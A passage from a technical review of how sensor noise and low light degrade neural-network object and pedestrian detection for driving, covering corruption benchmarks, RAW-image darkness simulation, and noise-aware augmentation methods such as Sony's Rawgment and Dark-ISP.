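Many networks use batch normalisation to keep their internal values on a steady scale. For each feature, a layer subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, both measured on the training images. These measurements are wrong for noisy images. If a feature had a variance of 1 in training and noise raises it to 4, its standard deviation doubles, and the next layer receives values on a scale it was not trained for.

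Schneider and colleagues corrected this by recomputing the averages and standard deviations on the corrupted images, without using labels or changing the learned weights. ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2 to 50.7 per cent, and reached 48.6 per cent with groups of only eight images. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reported 48.7 per cent with the same idea.

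The correction recovered a little under a third of the accuracy lost to corruption, averaged over all 15 types. Shifted statistics are therefore only part of the problem. Versions of ResNet-50 without batch normalisation still had an mCE of about 72. The correction also gave no benefit to large networks pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images. In a car, it would need a run of frames with similar noise, which would be available on a long night drive but not at the entrance to a tunnel.

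### Training on one noise and meeting another

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues trained networks on distorted images to sort them into 16 classes. A network trained on uniform noise, which shifts each pixel by a random amount within fixed limits, recognised objects in such noise better than people did. The same network did little better than guessing on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. The reverse was also true, although the two kinds of noise look much alike to people. Networks trained on all the other distortions at once reached only 11 to 14 per cent accuracy on the omitted noise, while a network trained on that noise exceeded 70 per cent.

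Two years later, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) found in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* that training with Gaussian noise did help against other corruptions, including some that are not noise. They tuned the strength of the noise and left half of the training images clean. They point out that Geirhos and colleagues had used far stronger noise. They also trained a second network to produce the noise that most confused the classifier, and taught the classifier to resist it. Schneider and colleagues measured an mCE of 63.4 for a ResNet-50 trained this way, against 76.7 for the ordinary one.

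The two findings are compatible. Mild noise probably trains a network to rely less on fine detail, which helps whenever fine detail is damaged. Very heavy noise leaves so little of the picture that the network may learn the peculiarities of that noise instead. However, *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) notes that training a network to rely less on fine detail can considerably reduce its performance on clean images. This could matter most for distant pedestrians, who appear in the image almost entirely as fine detail.

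### From classification to driving

*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) applied the same 15 corruptions to object detectors and focused mainly on autonomous driving. *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (Dong, Kang and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to models that locate objects in three dimensions. These models use cameras, LiDAR (which measures distance with laser pulses), or both.

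Dong and colleagues designed 27 corruptions, again with five severities, and applied them to three public driving datasets, KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo. The corruptions cover weather, sensor faults, motion, changes to the objects themselves, and poor alignment between camera and LiDAR. Only three are camera noise: Gaussian, uniform and impulse. Shot noise, the main kind in all but the darkest parts of an image, is missing.

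The table shows their results on nuScenes, which has six cameras around the car. The scores are mAP out of 100, averaged over ten classes. A detection counts as correct if its centre is close enough to the object's centre, measured on the ground plane, so this mAP does not use IoU.

| Model | Sensors | Clean | Gaussian | Uniform | Impulse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | Cameras | 23.9 | 4.0 | 8.1 | 3.6 |
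| PGD | Cameras | 23.2 | 4.3 | 8.5 | 3.8 |
| DETR3D | Cameras | 34.7 | 14.9 | 21.5 | 14.3 |
| BEVFormer | Cameras | 41.7 | 15.0 | 23.0 | 14.0 |
| FUTR3D | Cameras and LiDAR | 64.2 | 55.0 | 57.6 | 55.2 |
| TransFusion | Cameras and LiDAR | 66.4 | 64.5 | 65.3 | 64.4 |
| BEVFusion | Cameras and LiDAR | 68.5 | 64.4 | 65.8 | 64.3 |

Gaussian noise lowered BEVFormer's score by 64 per cent and FCOS3D's by 83 per cent. Of the corruptions Dong and colleagues applied to BEVFormer, only snow did more damage than Gaussian and impulse noise. FCOS3D and PGD process each camera separately, while DETR3D and BEVFormer combine the views. Combining views may help DETR3D and BEVFormer cope with noise, since an object near the edge of one image can also appear in another.

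BEVFormer led DETR3D by seven points on clean images, but Gaussian noise nearly eliminated that lead and impulse noise put DETR3D slightly ahead. If real noise has the same effect, a team choosing between the two by their scores on clean images would overestimate the difference in poor light.

The combined models lost much less because LiDAR still supplied clean measurements. TransFusion lost under two points, more because it depends little on its cameras than because it handles noise well. FUTR3D depends on them more and lost nine points. But when Dong and colleagues distorted the LiDAR data by adding errors to the car's estimated motion, FUTR3D still scored 31.9, while TransFusion fell to 9.0.

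*Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations* (2023) also found that image corruptions barely affected TransFusion and BEVFusion. Camera noise does more harm when the LiDAR data is also corrupted. On KITTI, Dong and colleagues found that a camera-LiDAR model with noise in both inputs did worse than models that used LiDAR alone. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) reports larger performance losses for every model tested when both sensors were corrupted.

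Dong and colleagues found that several common kinds of augmentation hardly improved robustness. Researchers still use their benchmark. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026), for example, applies it to a detector that uses large pretrained vision models.

### Larger pretrained models

*Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) compared several large image models on ImageNet, including their accuracy under shot noise. The noise reduced the accuracy of DINOv2, which was trained on a large set of unlabelled images, from 84.5 to 73.5 per cent. CLIP, a vision-language model trained to match images with their captions, fell from 68.3 to 44.1 per cent. ResNet-50 lost about as many points as CLIP, falling from 80.1 to 56.3 per cent.

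Large-scale training does not guarantee robustness to noise. DeiT, trained conventionally on labelled images, lost nine points, fewer than DINOv2. The leading vision-language systems of late 2026 are much newer than these models and may behave differently.

The same study tested networks trained only on computer-generated pictures. Shot noise cut the accuracy of one such ResNet-50 from 42.9 to 5.1 per cent, a loss of nearly nine tenths. The network trained on real photographs was much more accurate to begin with and lost less than a third of its accuracy. According to the paper, real photographs already contain some noise and blur, so a model trained on them learns a little robustness by accident.

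### Noise added to finished images

ImageNet-C and most of its successors add noise to finished 8-bit images instead of RAW ones. The main objection to these benchmarks is that the added noise differs from real sensor noise in how it depends on brightness, how errors in neighbouring pixels are related, and how clipping affects it.

The error in brightness is largest for ImageNet-C's shot noise. Suppose a white wall gives 1,000 electrons per pixel, a dark coat gives 10, and read noise is 3 electrons. After a gamma curve with a power of 0.45, the noise is about 3.6 levels on the wall and 6.3 on the coat, because the curve amplifies small differences in the shadows. ImageNet-C instead applies the Poisson formula after the gamma curve. If its constant is set to give the same 3.6 levels on the wall, it gives only 1.3 on the coat, about a fifth of the realistic amount. It therefore adds too little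 noise in dark areas, where people are hardest to see at night.

Plain Gaussian noise of 3.6 levels everywhere would come closer in this example. Matching the noise on the wall would also require a shot-noise constant of about 4,900, but the benchmark's mildest setting uses 60. The benchmark's noise is therefore much too strong overall for this scene, as well as badly distributed.

The benchmark's noise is also independent from pixel to pixel, whereas demosaicing and denoising turn sensor noise into blotches several pixels wide, which have more energy at low frequencies. Yin and colleagues found that training with independent noise made networks less robust at the lowest frequencies, so a remedy that works on the benchmark might work less well against a real camera's noise.

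Clipping also reduces contrast in the Gaussian noise test. Pixel values cannot go below 0 or above 255, so at severity 5 the average value of a black pixel rises to about 39 and that of a white pixel falls to about 216. This removes 30 per cent of the contrast between black and white. A camera that records dark values with an offset largely avoids this effect in dark pixels.

Dong and colleagues similarly criticize earlier benchmarks, calling many of their corruptions hypothetical and unrealistic for driving. Their own camera noise has the same weakness, since they add it to the datasets' finished images. They defend artificial corruption by arguing that it allows controlled tests and that nobody could collect every real combination of faults. Artificial corruption also keeps the scene identical, so any change in the score comes from the corruption.

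A further defence is that an unrealistic test may still rank models correctly. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, using segmentation models trained on Cityscapes. They scored each model on the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 3, and on ACDC, a set of real street photographs taken at night and in rain, snow and fog. The correlation between the two average scores was 0.759 (1 would be perfect), so the models that coped best with artificial damage also tended to cope best with real bad conditions.

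The agreement was much weaker for some individual conditions. The correlation between artificial and real snow was 0.867, but for fog it was only 0.349. The correlation between the brightness corruption and real night images was 0.270, which explains about 7 per cent of the variation between models. This correlation was likely to be weak because ImageNet-C's brightness corruption makes images brighter.

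Part of the overall correlation may also arise because better models tend to do better on every test. Dong and colleagues found that robustness largely followed clean accuracy. If the same is true here, a ranking by clean scores might have predicted the ACDC results nearly as well. Agnihotri and colleagues did not separately compare artificial noise with real sensor noise. Their result supports using the full set of corruptions for a rough ranking, but it does not show that the noise scores alone would identify the better detector on a dark road.

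## Finding pedestrians in the dark: a 2026 test with simulated light levels

In *Making the Discrete Continuous* (2026), Pais, Faccio and colleagues from the University of Glasgow and the Swiss imaging company Dotphoton tested how well a detector found people at different light levels. They simulated these levels by darkening RAW images, and measured the light in electrons per pixel. They chose this method because noise added to a finished photograph does not correspond to any definite level of darkness.

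### The limits of real dark photographs

The test images came from AODRaw, a public dataset of RAW photographs from *Towards RAW Object Detection in Diverse Conditions* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2024). The dataset covers streets, gardens, libraries and other places in nine combinations of light and weather. It has 7,785 images, half of them in low light, with 135,601 labelled objects in 62 categories, including 16,864 people.

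The images are 6,000 by 4,000 pixels, which is too large for most detectors, so Li and colleagues either shrink them or cut them into overlapping patches of 1,280 by 1,280 pixels. Pais and colleagues used patches because shrinking an image changes its noise. The test patches show 4,690 different people, but the total count is 9,650 because some people appear in more than one patch.

For each person, Pais and colleagues calculated the average number of electrons per pixel inside the box around them. They divided the people into ten groups by light level, each with about 500 correct detections. The detector's mAP, here the average of AP for people over IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, was between 28 and 35 out of 100 in every group. It was 32 in the darkest group and 28 in the brightest, so darkness appeared to make no difference.

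But the darkest group runs from 3 to 34 electrons, so its average could hide a sharp drop in detection at its lowest light levels. Pais and colleagues blame a shortage of data, writing that fewer than 100 people in the test set average under 100 electrons. Their results table contradicts this figure, with about 1,500 correct detections in its three darkest groups, all below 96 electrons. The shortage must be less severe than they suggest, though it may still be serious below ten electrons.

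Differences in people's size in the image can also hide the effect of light. The mAP was 11 for people whose boxes covered less than about 14,500 pixels (70 by 207, for example) and 57 for the largest. If the people in the dark photographs stood closer to the camera, their larger size could make up for the poor light.

### Thinning the electrons

To separate light from size, Pais and colleagues showed the detector the same people at different light levels. They began by converting each RAW value y into a number of electrons x, using

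y = gx + b + ε

Here g is the gain in levels per electron, b is the black level (the value the camera records in darkness) and ε is the read noise. Suppose the gain is 0.25 and the black level is 512. A pixel that reads 762 is 250 levels above black, so it collected about 1,000 electrons.

To simulate a hundredth of the light, a program can keep each electron with a probability of 1 in 100 and discard the rest. Statisticians call this thinning. If the original count has a mean of μ and the program keeps a fraction r, the new mean is rμ. The variance comes from two sources. Chance decides which electrons survive, which contributes r(1 − r)μ, and the original count was itself random, which contributes r²μ. The sum is

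r(1 − r)μ + r²μ = rμ

The variance equals the mean, as in a real exposure with less light. Dividing every pixel value by 100 gives the same mean but a variance of only r²μ.

Thinning or dividing the image also removes almost all of the original read noise. A real dark exposure would contain the full read noise, so the program has to add it back. The table assumes a read noise of 3 electrons.

| Image | Mean electrons | Total noise | SNR |
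|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000 | 31.8 | 31.5 |
| Every value divided by 100 | 10 | 0.3 | 31.5 |
| Thinned to 1 in 100, with new read noise | 10 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Real exposure with a hundredth of the light | 10 | 4.4 | 2.3 |

The divided image is dark but as clean as the original, with about a fourteenth of the noise of a real exposure that dark. In a real exposure, the difference between a coat pixel with 10 electrons and a wall pixel with 14 has an SNR of only 0.6. In the divided image it would have an SNR of 8.1, making the coat far too easy to find.

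Pais and colleagues describe their method as thinning, but the work they cite for it, *RAW-Adapter* (2024), uses a shortcut. It multiplies the image by r and then adds Gaussian noise suited to the new brightness, much as *Multitask AET with Orthogonal Tangent Regularity for Dark Object Detection* (Cui, Qi and colleagues, 2022) did. The original image's noise, scaled by r, is still present, so the shot-noise variance is (r + r²)μ instead of rμ. This is 1 per cent too high when r is 1/100 and 50 per cent too high when r is 1/2. The shortcut therefore works well for strong darkening, except at very low counts, where Gaussian and Poisson noise differ.

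The last step converts the electrons back into digital levels. With the original gain of 0.25, ten electrons produce a pixel value 2.5 levels above black. If the program raises the gain a hundredfold, as a camera might in the dark, the value is 250 levels above black, as bright as the original pixel but much noisier.

### Performance at each light level

The detector was a Cascade R-CNN, which proposes regions that may contain objects and then refines the boxes around them in several stages. Its backbone, the part that extracts image features, was ConvNeXt, a convolutional network. Li and colleagues had trained it on ImageNet photographs converted into simulated RAW images, then on the AODRaw patches.

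Pais and colleagues excluded boxes whose proportions suggested that the edge of a patch had cut the person off, then selected the 500 remaining people with the most electrons per pixel. They re-rendered these examples at 27 light levels, from about 7,000 electrons down to 3. The people, their sizes and their labelled boxes stayed the same. The main test also kept the gain constant, while a supplementary test raised it in proportion to the loss of light.

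| Mean electrons per pixel | mAP, gain unchanged | mAP, gain raised |
|---|---|---|
| 2,986 | 30 | 29 |
| 965 | 29 | 29 |
| 101 | 23 | 28 |
| 33 | 18 | 27 |
| 14 | 10 | 26 |
| 11 | 6 | 24 |
| 5 | 0 | 22 |
| 3 | 0 | 20 |

At unchanged gain, mAP fell from about 30 at 1,000 electrons to less than 10 at ten electrons, and below 3.5 electrons the detector found nobody. Poorly placed boxes can't account for this. At the lenient IoU threshold of 0.5, AP still fell from 57 at 965 electrons to 14 at 11 electrons. (The column headings in the published table run in the wrong order, so these figures appear there under a threshold of 0.9.)

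Pais and colleagues discarded every box with a confidence below 0.50. Their scores therefore fall when the detector becomes less confident, even if it still puts a box in the right place. A lower threshold might recover some of the missed people but also produce more false alarms.

### The effect of gain

Raising the gain prevented most of the loss. At 11 electrons, it reduced the drop in mAP, measured from the 965-electron level, from 23 points to 5. Even at two electrons, the lowest level in the supplementary test, the drop with the gain raised was 19 points.

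The low-gain images contain nearly the same information. In the example with a gain of 0.25, rounding to whole levels increases the noise of a ten-electron signal only from 4.4 to 4.5 electrons. Software could multiply the values by 100 afterwards and recover almost the same picture. The detector probably failed mainly because its input values were far smaller than those in its training images. Pais and colleagues acknowledge that training on RAW images had not made the detector insensitive to the camera's gain.

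Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *RAWild*, found a similar weakness. They trained detectors on three RAW datasets, including AODRaw, and then changed the exposure, colour temperature and bit depth of the test images. Accuracy dropped sharply whenever any of the three differed from the training conditions.

The 3.5-electron threshold coincides with the level at which a pixel with 3 electrons of read noise has an SNR of 1. It is not a physical limit on detection, because a detector can combine many pixels, and this one still scored 20 at three electrons when the gain was raised. Any physical limit would also depend on the sensor. *Machine vision with small numbers of detected photons per inference* (2026) uses a laboratory camera with a read noise below 0.3 electrons, which would reach an SNR of 1 at about 1.1 electrons.

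Gain probably also explains much of the flat result on real photographs. AODRaw's dark pictures were taken at suitable ISO settings, which control gain. In the simulation with raised gain, mAP was still 27 at 33 electrons, so a real group spanning 3 to 34 electrons would show only a modest drop, even without a shortage of very dark examples.

A car's camera also raises its gain at night, so the results with raised gain are usually more relevant. But an ordinary camera applies one gain to the whole frame. Headlights and street lamps may keep that gain low while the pixels that image a person outside the beam collect only a few electrons each. The detector's performance could then fall between the two columns of the table.

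The figures in the raised-gain column may be too optimistic at the lowest light levels. Pais and colleagues describe changing only the gain in that test. If they left the read noise fixed in digital levels, a hundredfold increase in gain would have made that noise a hundred times smaller in electrons. At a signal of two electrons, shot noise is 1.4 electrons, and adding a read noise of 3 electrons brings the total to 3.3.

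Once the gain is correct, any remaining loss comes from noise, which multiplication cannot remove. According to *Automatic Labelling for Low-Light Pedestrian Detection* (2025), adding an infrared camera or LiDAR can work better than enhancing the visible-light image, because these sensors depend less on lighting.

### A check against real darkness

The simulation is only useful if the detector responds to simulated darkness as it does to real darkness. To check this, Pais and colleagues paired 500 people in normal light with 500 people of similar size in real low-light photographs. They darkened each normal-light example to its partner's light level and used the same gain. They did this three times with different people, 3,000 in all.

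The table gives the average scores, with one standard deviation over the three runs. For comparison, it includes images darkened by plain division.

| Score | Real dark images | Thinned, gain matched | Divided, gain matched | Divided, gain unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mAP | 30 ± 2 | 31 ± 1 | 33 ± 1 | 26 ± 1 |
| AP at IoU 0.50 | 63 ± 3 | 62 ± 4 | 65 ± 3 | 51 ± 2 |
| AP at IoU 0.75 | 24 ± 4 | 29 ± 2 | 31 ± 1 | 25 ± 2 |
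| AP at IoU 0.80 | 15 ± 2 | 18 ± 1 | 19 ± 1 | 15 ± 1 |

The thinned images came closest to the real ones on mAP, as expected from the noise calculation. Correcting the noise changed mAP by only two points, while matching the gain changed it by seven. Adjusting the black level and read noise as well made almost no difference.

This evidence is encouraging but fairly weak. Three runs can't rule out small differences. Because the comparison pools people from the whole low-light range, it doesn't confirm the simulation separately at ten electrons and below, where the collapse occurred in the main test. Wei and colleagues found that real read noise in near darkness includes stripes and extreme values, which the Poisson-Gaussian model leaves out.

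At strict overlap thresholds, detection scores were higher on the simulated images than on the real ones. Pais and colleagues suggest that the labels may be responsible, because annotators draw less accurate boxes on dark photographs, whereas the simulated images keep the boxes drawn on well-lit ones. This is plausible, since an error of a few pixels matters most at a strict threshold. But the simulation may also leave out something that makes boxes harder to place in real images, such as motion blur from a long exposure. Having annotators label the simulated dark images from scratch would help to distinguish the two explanations.

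A darkened daytime picture also keeps its daytime shadows and colours, and it has no glare from lamps. *RAW-Adapter* (Cui, Yang and Harada, 2025), an extended version of the 2024 paper, simulates a night street more closely by combining low light with lens flare. This combination is one of 17 simulated corruptions in its benchmark for RAW images.

Four of the Glasgow study's six authors list the imaging company Dotphoton as an affiliation, and the company helped to fund the lead author's doctorate. The researchers argue for the value of synthetic RAW data, in which Dotphoton may have a commercial interest. However, they also published the supplementary test that undercuts their most striking result.

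### Other measurements in low light

The study covers one camera model and one detector, so other results are needed to judge how typical its findings are. Li and colleagues had claimed that their training method made models more robust to darkness and noise, based on tests in which models classified simulated RAW versions of ImageNet photographs. Reducing the average brightness about tenfold lowered accuracy by 4.6 percentage points with their method and 14.0 with conventional training.

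This is compatible with the Glasgow results, which show that robustness to a moderate loss of light does not guarantee robustness to a severe one. At unchanged gain, a roughly tenfold reduction from 965 to 101 electrons lowered mAP by only six points, and the next tenfold reduction caused most of the total drop.

Detection scores on AODRaw do fall in real low light. The table covers all 62 categories. The first row is the detector that Pais and colleagues tested, with scores from *Towards RAW Object Detection in Diverse Conditions* (2025), the conference version of the AODRaw paper. ILLRAW is Wang and colleagues' method, and the two YOLO models are small detectors built for speed.

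| Detector | AP, clear daylight | AP, low light | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN with ConvNeXt, on patches | 33.6 | 28.9 | 14% |
| Cascade R-CNN with ILLRAW | 26.7 | 20.9 | 22% |
| YOLO-MS-XS | 28.2 | 22.4 | 21% |
| YOLOv8-n | 21.4 | 16.3 | 24% |

The ConvNeXt detector lost the smallest share of its score, so a car that relies on a small, fast model might do worse in the dark than the Glasgow results suggest. Low light is only one cause of these losses. The low-light photographs also show different scenes from the daylight ones, nearly a third are indoors, and some include rain or fog.

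Tests on another dataset, PASCALRAW, avoid that problem because they simulate darkness on the same scenes. Wang and colleagues report an AP of 88.7 in normal light and 84.7 in simulated darkness. Liu and colleagues found a larger drop, from 86.6 to 76.7 at an IoU threshold of 0.5, for a detector that took RAW images without special processing.

Neither result contradicts the collapse in the Glasgow test, because the darkening was much milder. The darkening method from *RAW-Adapter* leaves 5 to 40 per cent of the light. A pixel that collected 5,000 electrons would keep at least 250, and at about that level the Glasgow detector still had an mAP of 27, even with the gain unchanged. *RAW-Adapter* also retrained its detectors for each lighting condition. With a ResNet-50 backbone, its detection method scored 89.7 in normal light and 86.6 in simulated darkness, while a detector given images that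 had only been demosaiced fell from 89.2 to 82.6.

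## Training a person detector with realistic noise: Sony's method

A detector trained on dark, noisy images should work better at night. Such images are scarce and hard to label, so developers usually alter well-lit ones instead. *Rawgment* (2022), by Yoshimura, Otsuka and colleagues at Sony, describes a way to make the altered images match what a camera would record. Their program darkens the RAW image before the ISP processes it, then adds the noise that a darker exposure would contain. Pais and colleagues used simulated darkness to test a detector, while the Sony team used it for training. Developers also retrain detectors on compressed images to help them handle compression.

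### Changing brightness before the ISP

Augmentation programs usually multiply the pixel values of a finished picture or add a constant to them. Suppose the light from a wall reaches half of the sensor's maximum, and a dark coat returns a hundredth as much. After a gamma curve with a power of 0.45, their pixel values are about 187 and 24 out of 255. If a program darkens the picture by subtracting 20 levels, they become 167 and 4. In a real photograph, the light from the wall would have to fall by 22 per cent and the light from the coat by 98 per cent to produce these values, whereas dimming a street lamp would reduce both by the same fraction.

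Multiplication does less damage. After a pure power curve, halving the finished values has the same effect on brightness as cutting the light to about a fifth, but it leaves the SNR unchanged. Many ISPs use more complicated curves, for which there is no simple equivalence.

Multiplying the RAW values by 0.1 instead gives every pixel the correct average value for a tenth of the light, so only the noise is wrong.

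### Deriving the correction

Yoshimura and colleagues start from the Poisson-Gaussian model and approximate the shot noise as Gaussian. They split read noise into a part that arises before the amplifier, with variance σ_d², and a part that arises after it, with variance σ_r². The amplifier multiplies the first part by the gain g but does not affect the second. For a pixel with mean value μ, the variance is

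σ² = gαμ + g²σ_d² + σ_r²

In practice, α is a fitted conversion factor. The paper calls it the sensor's quantum efficiency, which can't be right because the number of electrons follows a Poisson distribution whatever the quantum efficiency. With g in levels per electron, the slope of the noise line would therefore be g alone. The wrong label doesn't affect the correction, which uses only the product gα, and calibration measures that product directly as the slope.

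Now suppose the light falls to a fraction p of its original level while the gain stays the same. Multiplying the pixel values by p multiplies all the existing variance by p². In a real exposure, the shot-noise variance would fall only by a factor of p, and the read noise would not fall at all. The program must add the difference:

added variance = p(1 − p)gαμ + (1 − p²)(g²σ_d² + σ_r²)

The table shows a worked example of cutting the light to a tenth of its original level, for a pixel with a signal of 100, a gain and slope of 1, and read-noise variances of 4 before the amplifier and 1 after it.

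| Variance | Shot noise | Read noise before amplifier | Read noise after amplifier | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 100 | 4 | 1 | 105 |
| After multiplying by 0.1 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 1.05 |
| Real exposure with a tenth of the light | 10 | 4 | 1 | 15 |
| Noise to add | 9 | 3.96 | 0.99 | 13.95 |

Earlier methods treated the source image as noise-free, so they would add the full 15 and end with a variance of 16.05, only 7 per cent too high. The error is larger when the darkening is mild. At half the light, the scaled image already has a variance of 26.25 and the target is 55. Earlier methods would add the full 55 and reach 81.25, about 48 per cent too high, while the Sony method adds only the missing 28.75. In photographs of a colour chart, too, ignoring the existing noise hardly mattered at a tenth of the light but left a clear mismatch at half.

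The full formula also covers changes in gain. If the camera raises the gain tenfold to compensate for the lost light, the signal returns to 100 but the variance rises to 1,401. The SNR is then 2.7, compared with 2.6 at the original gain and 9.8 in the original image. Training on images at both gains could reduce a detector's strong dependence on the camera's gain, the weakness that Pais and colleagues found.

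The formula requires the pixel's true mean, which is unknown, so the program uses the noisy measured value. This is a rough substitute in the darkest pixels, where the noise can be as large as the signal. The method also can't make an image realistically brighter. Doubling the light in the example should give a variance of 205, but doubling the pixel values gives 420, and adding noise can't remove the excess.

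Simulating camera shake by averaging neighbouring pixels removes noise that a real shaken image would contain. Averaging five pixels, each with a signal of 100, reduces their variance from 105 to 21. In a real shaken exposure, the light moves across the sensor before the camera reads out the pixels. Each pixel still collects a random number of photons and receives the full read noise, so its variance stays at 105. The Sony program therefore adds noise with a variance of 84 to the blurred image.

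### Calibrating the sensor

To find the three noise parameters, Yoshimura and colleagues photographed a chart with 24 coloured patches. They took two bursts of 100 RAW images at each of three gains, under different lighting, and calculated the mean and variance of each sampled pixel over time. This gave 27,648 pairs of values per gain. A straight line fitted the pairs well at every gain, with an R² of at least 0.98. They obtained α from the slopes of the three lines and used the intercepts to separate the two kinds of read noise.

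Measuring noise over time avoids errors from uneven brightness across the lens, but it leaves out fixed-pattern noise. When the program darkens an image to a tenth of its brightness, it also shrinks any permanent differences between the pixels' dark readings to a tenth. In a real sensor, those differences would stay the same.

The team also tested whether the noise was Gaussian. Most pixels passed, but some dark ones failed, which the researchers attribute to those pixels taking so few distinct values. The test doesn't rule out the rare extreme values that Wei and colleagues found in near darkness, because a hundred frames would contain few of them.

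### What the detector gained

For a person detector, the team collected 18,880 training images and 2,800 test images with a sensor developed at Sony. Most of the training images show normally lit scenes from fixed camera positions. The test images show extreme darkness or very high contrast, and strong camera shake affects about half of them. Labelling the test images was slow because annotators had to adjust the processing of each one several times before they could make out the whole scene. The method is meant to avoid repeating this work for a large training set.

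Yoshimura and colleagues mainly used TTFNet, a fast-training detector with a small ResNet-18 backbone, and trained it from scratch. In the supplement, they repeated the main comparisons with Deformable DETR, a transformer-based detector with a larger backbone pretrained on ImageNet. The ISP consisted only of a tone curve, either a fixed gamma curve or one with three parameters that they trained together with the detector. The scores are AP for people, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. All the rows include changes to colour, brightness and blur.

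| Augmentation | TTFNet, fixed curve | TTFNet, trained curve | Deformable DETR, fixed curve | Deformable DETR, trained curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the ISP | 20.4 | – | 40.2 | – |
| On RAW, noise uncorrected | 43.3 | 43.8 | 46.8 | 47.5 |
| On RAW, noise corrected | 45.3 | 48.3 | 51.5 | 52.0 |

With TTFNet and the fixed curve, moving the augmentation to the RAW image added 22.9 points, and correcting the noise added another 2.0. Yoshimura and colleagues base their claim that their method doubles accuracy on these results.

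That claim depends on a weak baseline. The researchers chose the strength of the after-ISP augmentation using a different, more elaborate ISP, then applied the same settings to the fixed curve. Those settings multiply contrast by 0.1 to 10. The fixed curve raises light to the power of one fifth, so multiplying its output by 0.1 is equivalent to dividing the light by 100,000. Many of the training images must have been almost black or almost white. A range chosen for this curve would probably have narrowed the gap, though these results don't show by how much.

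The elaborate ISP, which experts had tuned to produce good-looking pictures, is a stronger baseline. With ordinary augmentation afterwards, it scored 46.8 with TTFNet and 51.6 with Deformable DETR. The complete Sony method scored 1.5 and 0.4 points higher. A single tone curve and realistic training noise therefore worked about as well as a full professional ISP, which is useful, but the gain over this baseline was much less than a doubling.

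The evidence for the noise correction is clearer, because each comparison changes only the correction. It added between 2.0 and 4.7 points in the four columns of the table. Most of this gain comes simply from adding realistic noise. In a test of TTFNet with the fixed curve and no blur augmentation, the score was 40.9 without added noise, 43.5 with noise added as if the source image were clean, and 44.6 when the added noise allowed for the noise already present. With the trained curve, the corresponding scores were 44.4, 47.7 and 48.1.

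### Denoising first or detecting from RAW

A developer who does not want to retrain a detector on noise can clean the image before detection, or give the detector the RAW data and let it learn its own processing. *Dark-ISP* (Guo, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared these two approaches on real and simulated dark images.

Their own method, Dark-ISP, is a small trainable ISP placed in front of a detector. Its first stage converts the four colour samples in each block of the Bayer pattern into red, green and blue with a matrix that performs white balance and colour correction. A network adjusts this matrix for each pixel. The second stage brightens the shadows with a tone curve built for each pixel from a set of simple polynomials. The detector's errors train both stages, so the output doesn't need to look good to a person. The team compared Dark-ISP with SID, a network pretrained to remove noise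 from dark RAW images.

The table shows mAP. LOD contains 2,230 dark photographs from a Canon camera, NOD contains night images from a Sony and a Nikon camera, and SynCOCO contains COCO photographs converted into dark RAW images. The LOD scores use a different definition of mAP, so they are comparable only with each other.

| Test images | Conventional ISP | SID denoising first | Dark-ISP |
|---|---|---|---|
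| LOD, ResNet-50 backbone | 67.3 | 64.7 | 70.4 |
| NOD, Sony | 28.3 | 27.4 | 31.5 |
| NOD, Nikon | 27.4 | 22.2 | 29.9 |
| SynCOCO | 21.5 | 21.2 | 23.1 |

Denoising first with SID gave worse results than conventional processing in every row, even though Guo and colleagues report that SID removed the noise effectively. They conclude that giving the pretrained detector images like those it was trained on matters more than removing noise.

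On LOD, numerical precision seems to have mattered more than Dark-ISP's learned processing. The conventional ISP scored 59.1 on compressed images with fewer bits per pixel. Using the full RAW data raised the score by 8.2 points, and Dark-ISP added another 3.1. On SynCOCO, however, the extra precision raised the score by only 0.1 points.

A later test by Liu and colleagues reversed the ranking. They retrained Dark-ISP on LOD with the same type of detector and backbone, and it scored 55.6, below the 58.8 of their conventional ISP. On the simulated dark images of PASCALRAW, Dark-ISP scored 71.4 and the conventional ISP 83.9. The two teams used different pretrained weights and training schedules, so the advantage of Dark-ISP may depend heavily on such choices. Liu and colleagues were also promoting a competing method.

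ILLRAW, the method of Wang and colleagues, replaces the detector's first layer with one designed for RAW data instead of producing an ordinary colour image. One branch of the layer focuses on the green pixels, which are usually the brightest and so preserve more detail in shadows. Another focuses on the red and blue pixels, which saturate later and so preserve more detail in highlights. The layer uses a map of light and dark regions to guide how it combines the two.

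ILLRAW raised the mAP of a Cascade R-CNN detector on AODRaw to 23.3, compared with 18.4 for finished images and 18.1 for RAW images without the new layer. On low-light images alone, it beat finished images by 4.8 points. With Deformable DETR, ILLRAW reached 22.3, compared with 16.6 for finished images and 20.5 for RAW images without the layer. The benefit of RAW data alone therefore depends strongly on the detector.

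ILLRAW scored 62.3 on LOD and Dark-ISP scored 70.4, but these results come from separate papers whose experiments evidently differ too much for a direct comparison. RAW-Adapter, which appears in both papers, scored 62.1 in one and 66.2 in the other.

Yoshimura and colleagues also tried RAW input with no ISP. With their noise-corrected augmentation, TTFNet scored 32.8 without a tone curve and 45.3 with one. Noise correction slightly lowered the score in the tests without a curve. These results and those for Dark-ISP and ILLRAW suggest a detector can work without a conventional ISP but still needs something to spread out the dark values.

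No experiment here compares all three approaches on the same images. The evidence against a separate denoiser is the most consistent, though it comes mainly from tests of one older denoiser. Choosing between realistic training noise and a RAW detector is harder. Training with realistic noise adds no computation when the detector runs, while a RAW detector may extract more information from the sensor but requires RAW data in the finished product.

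### Why a cleaner picture may not help

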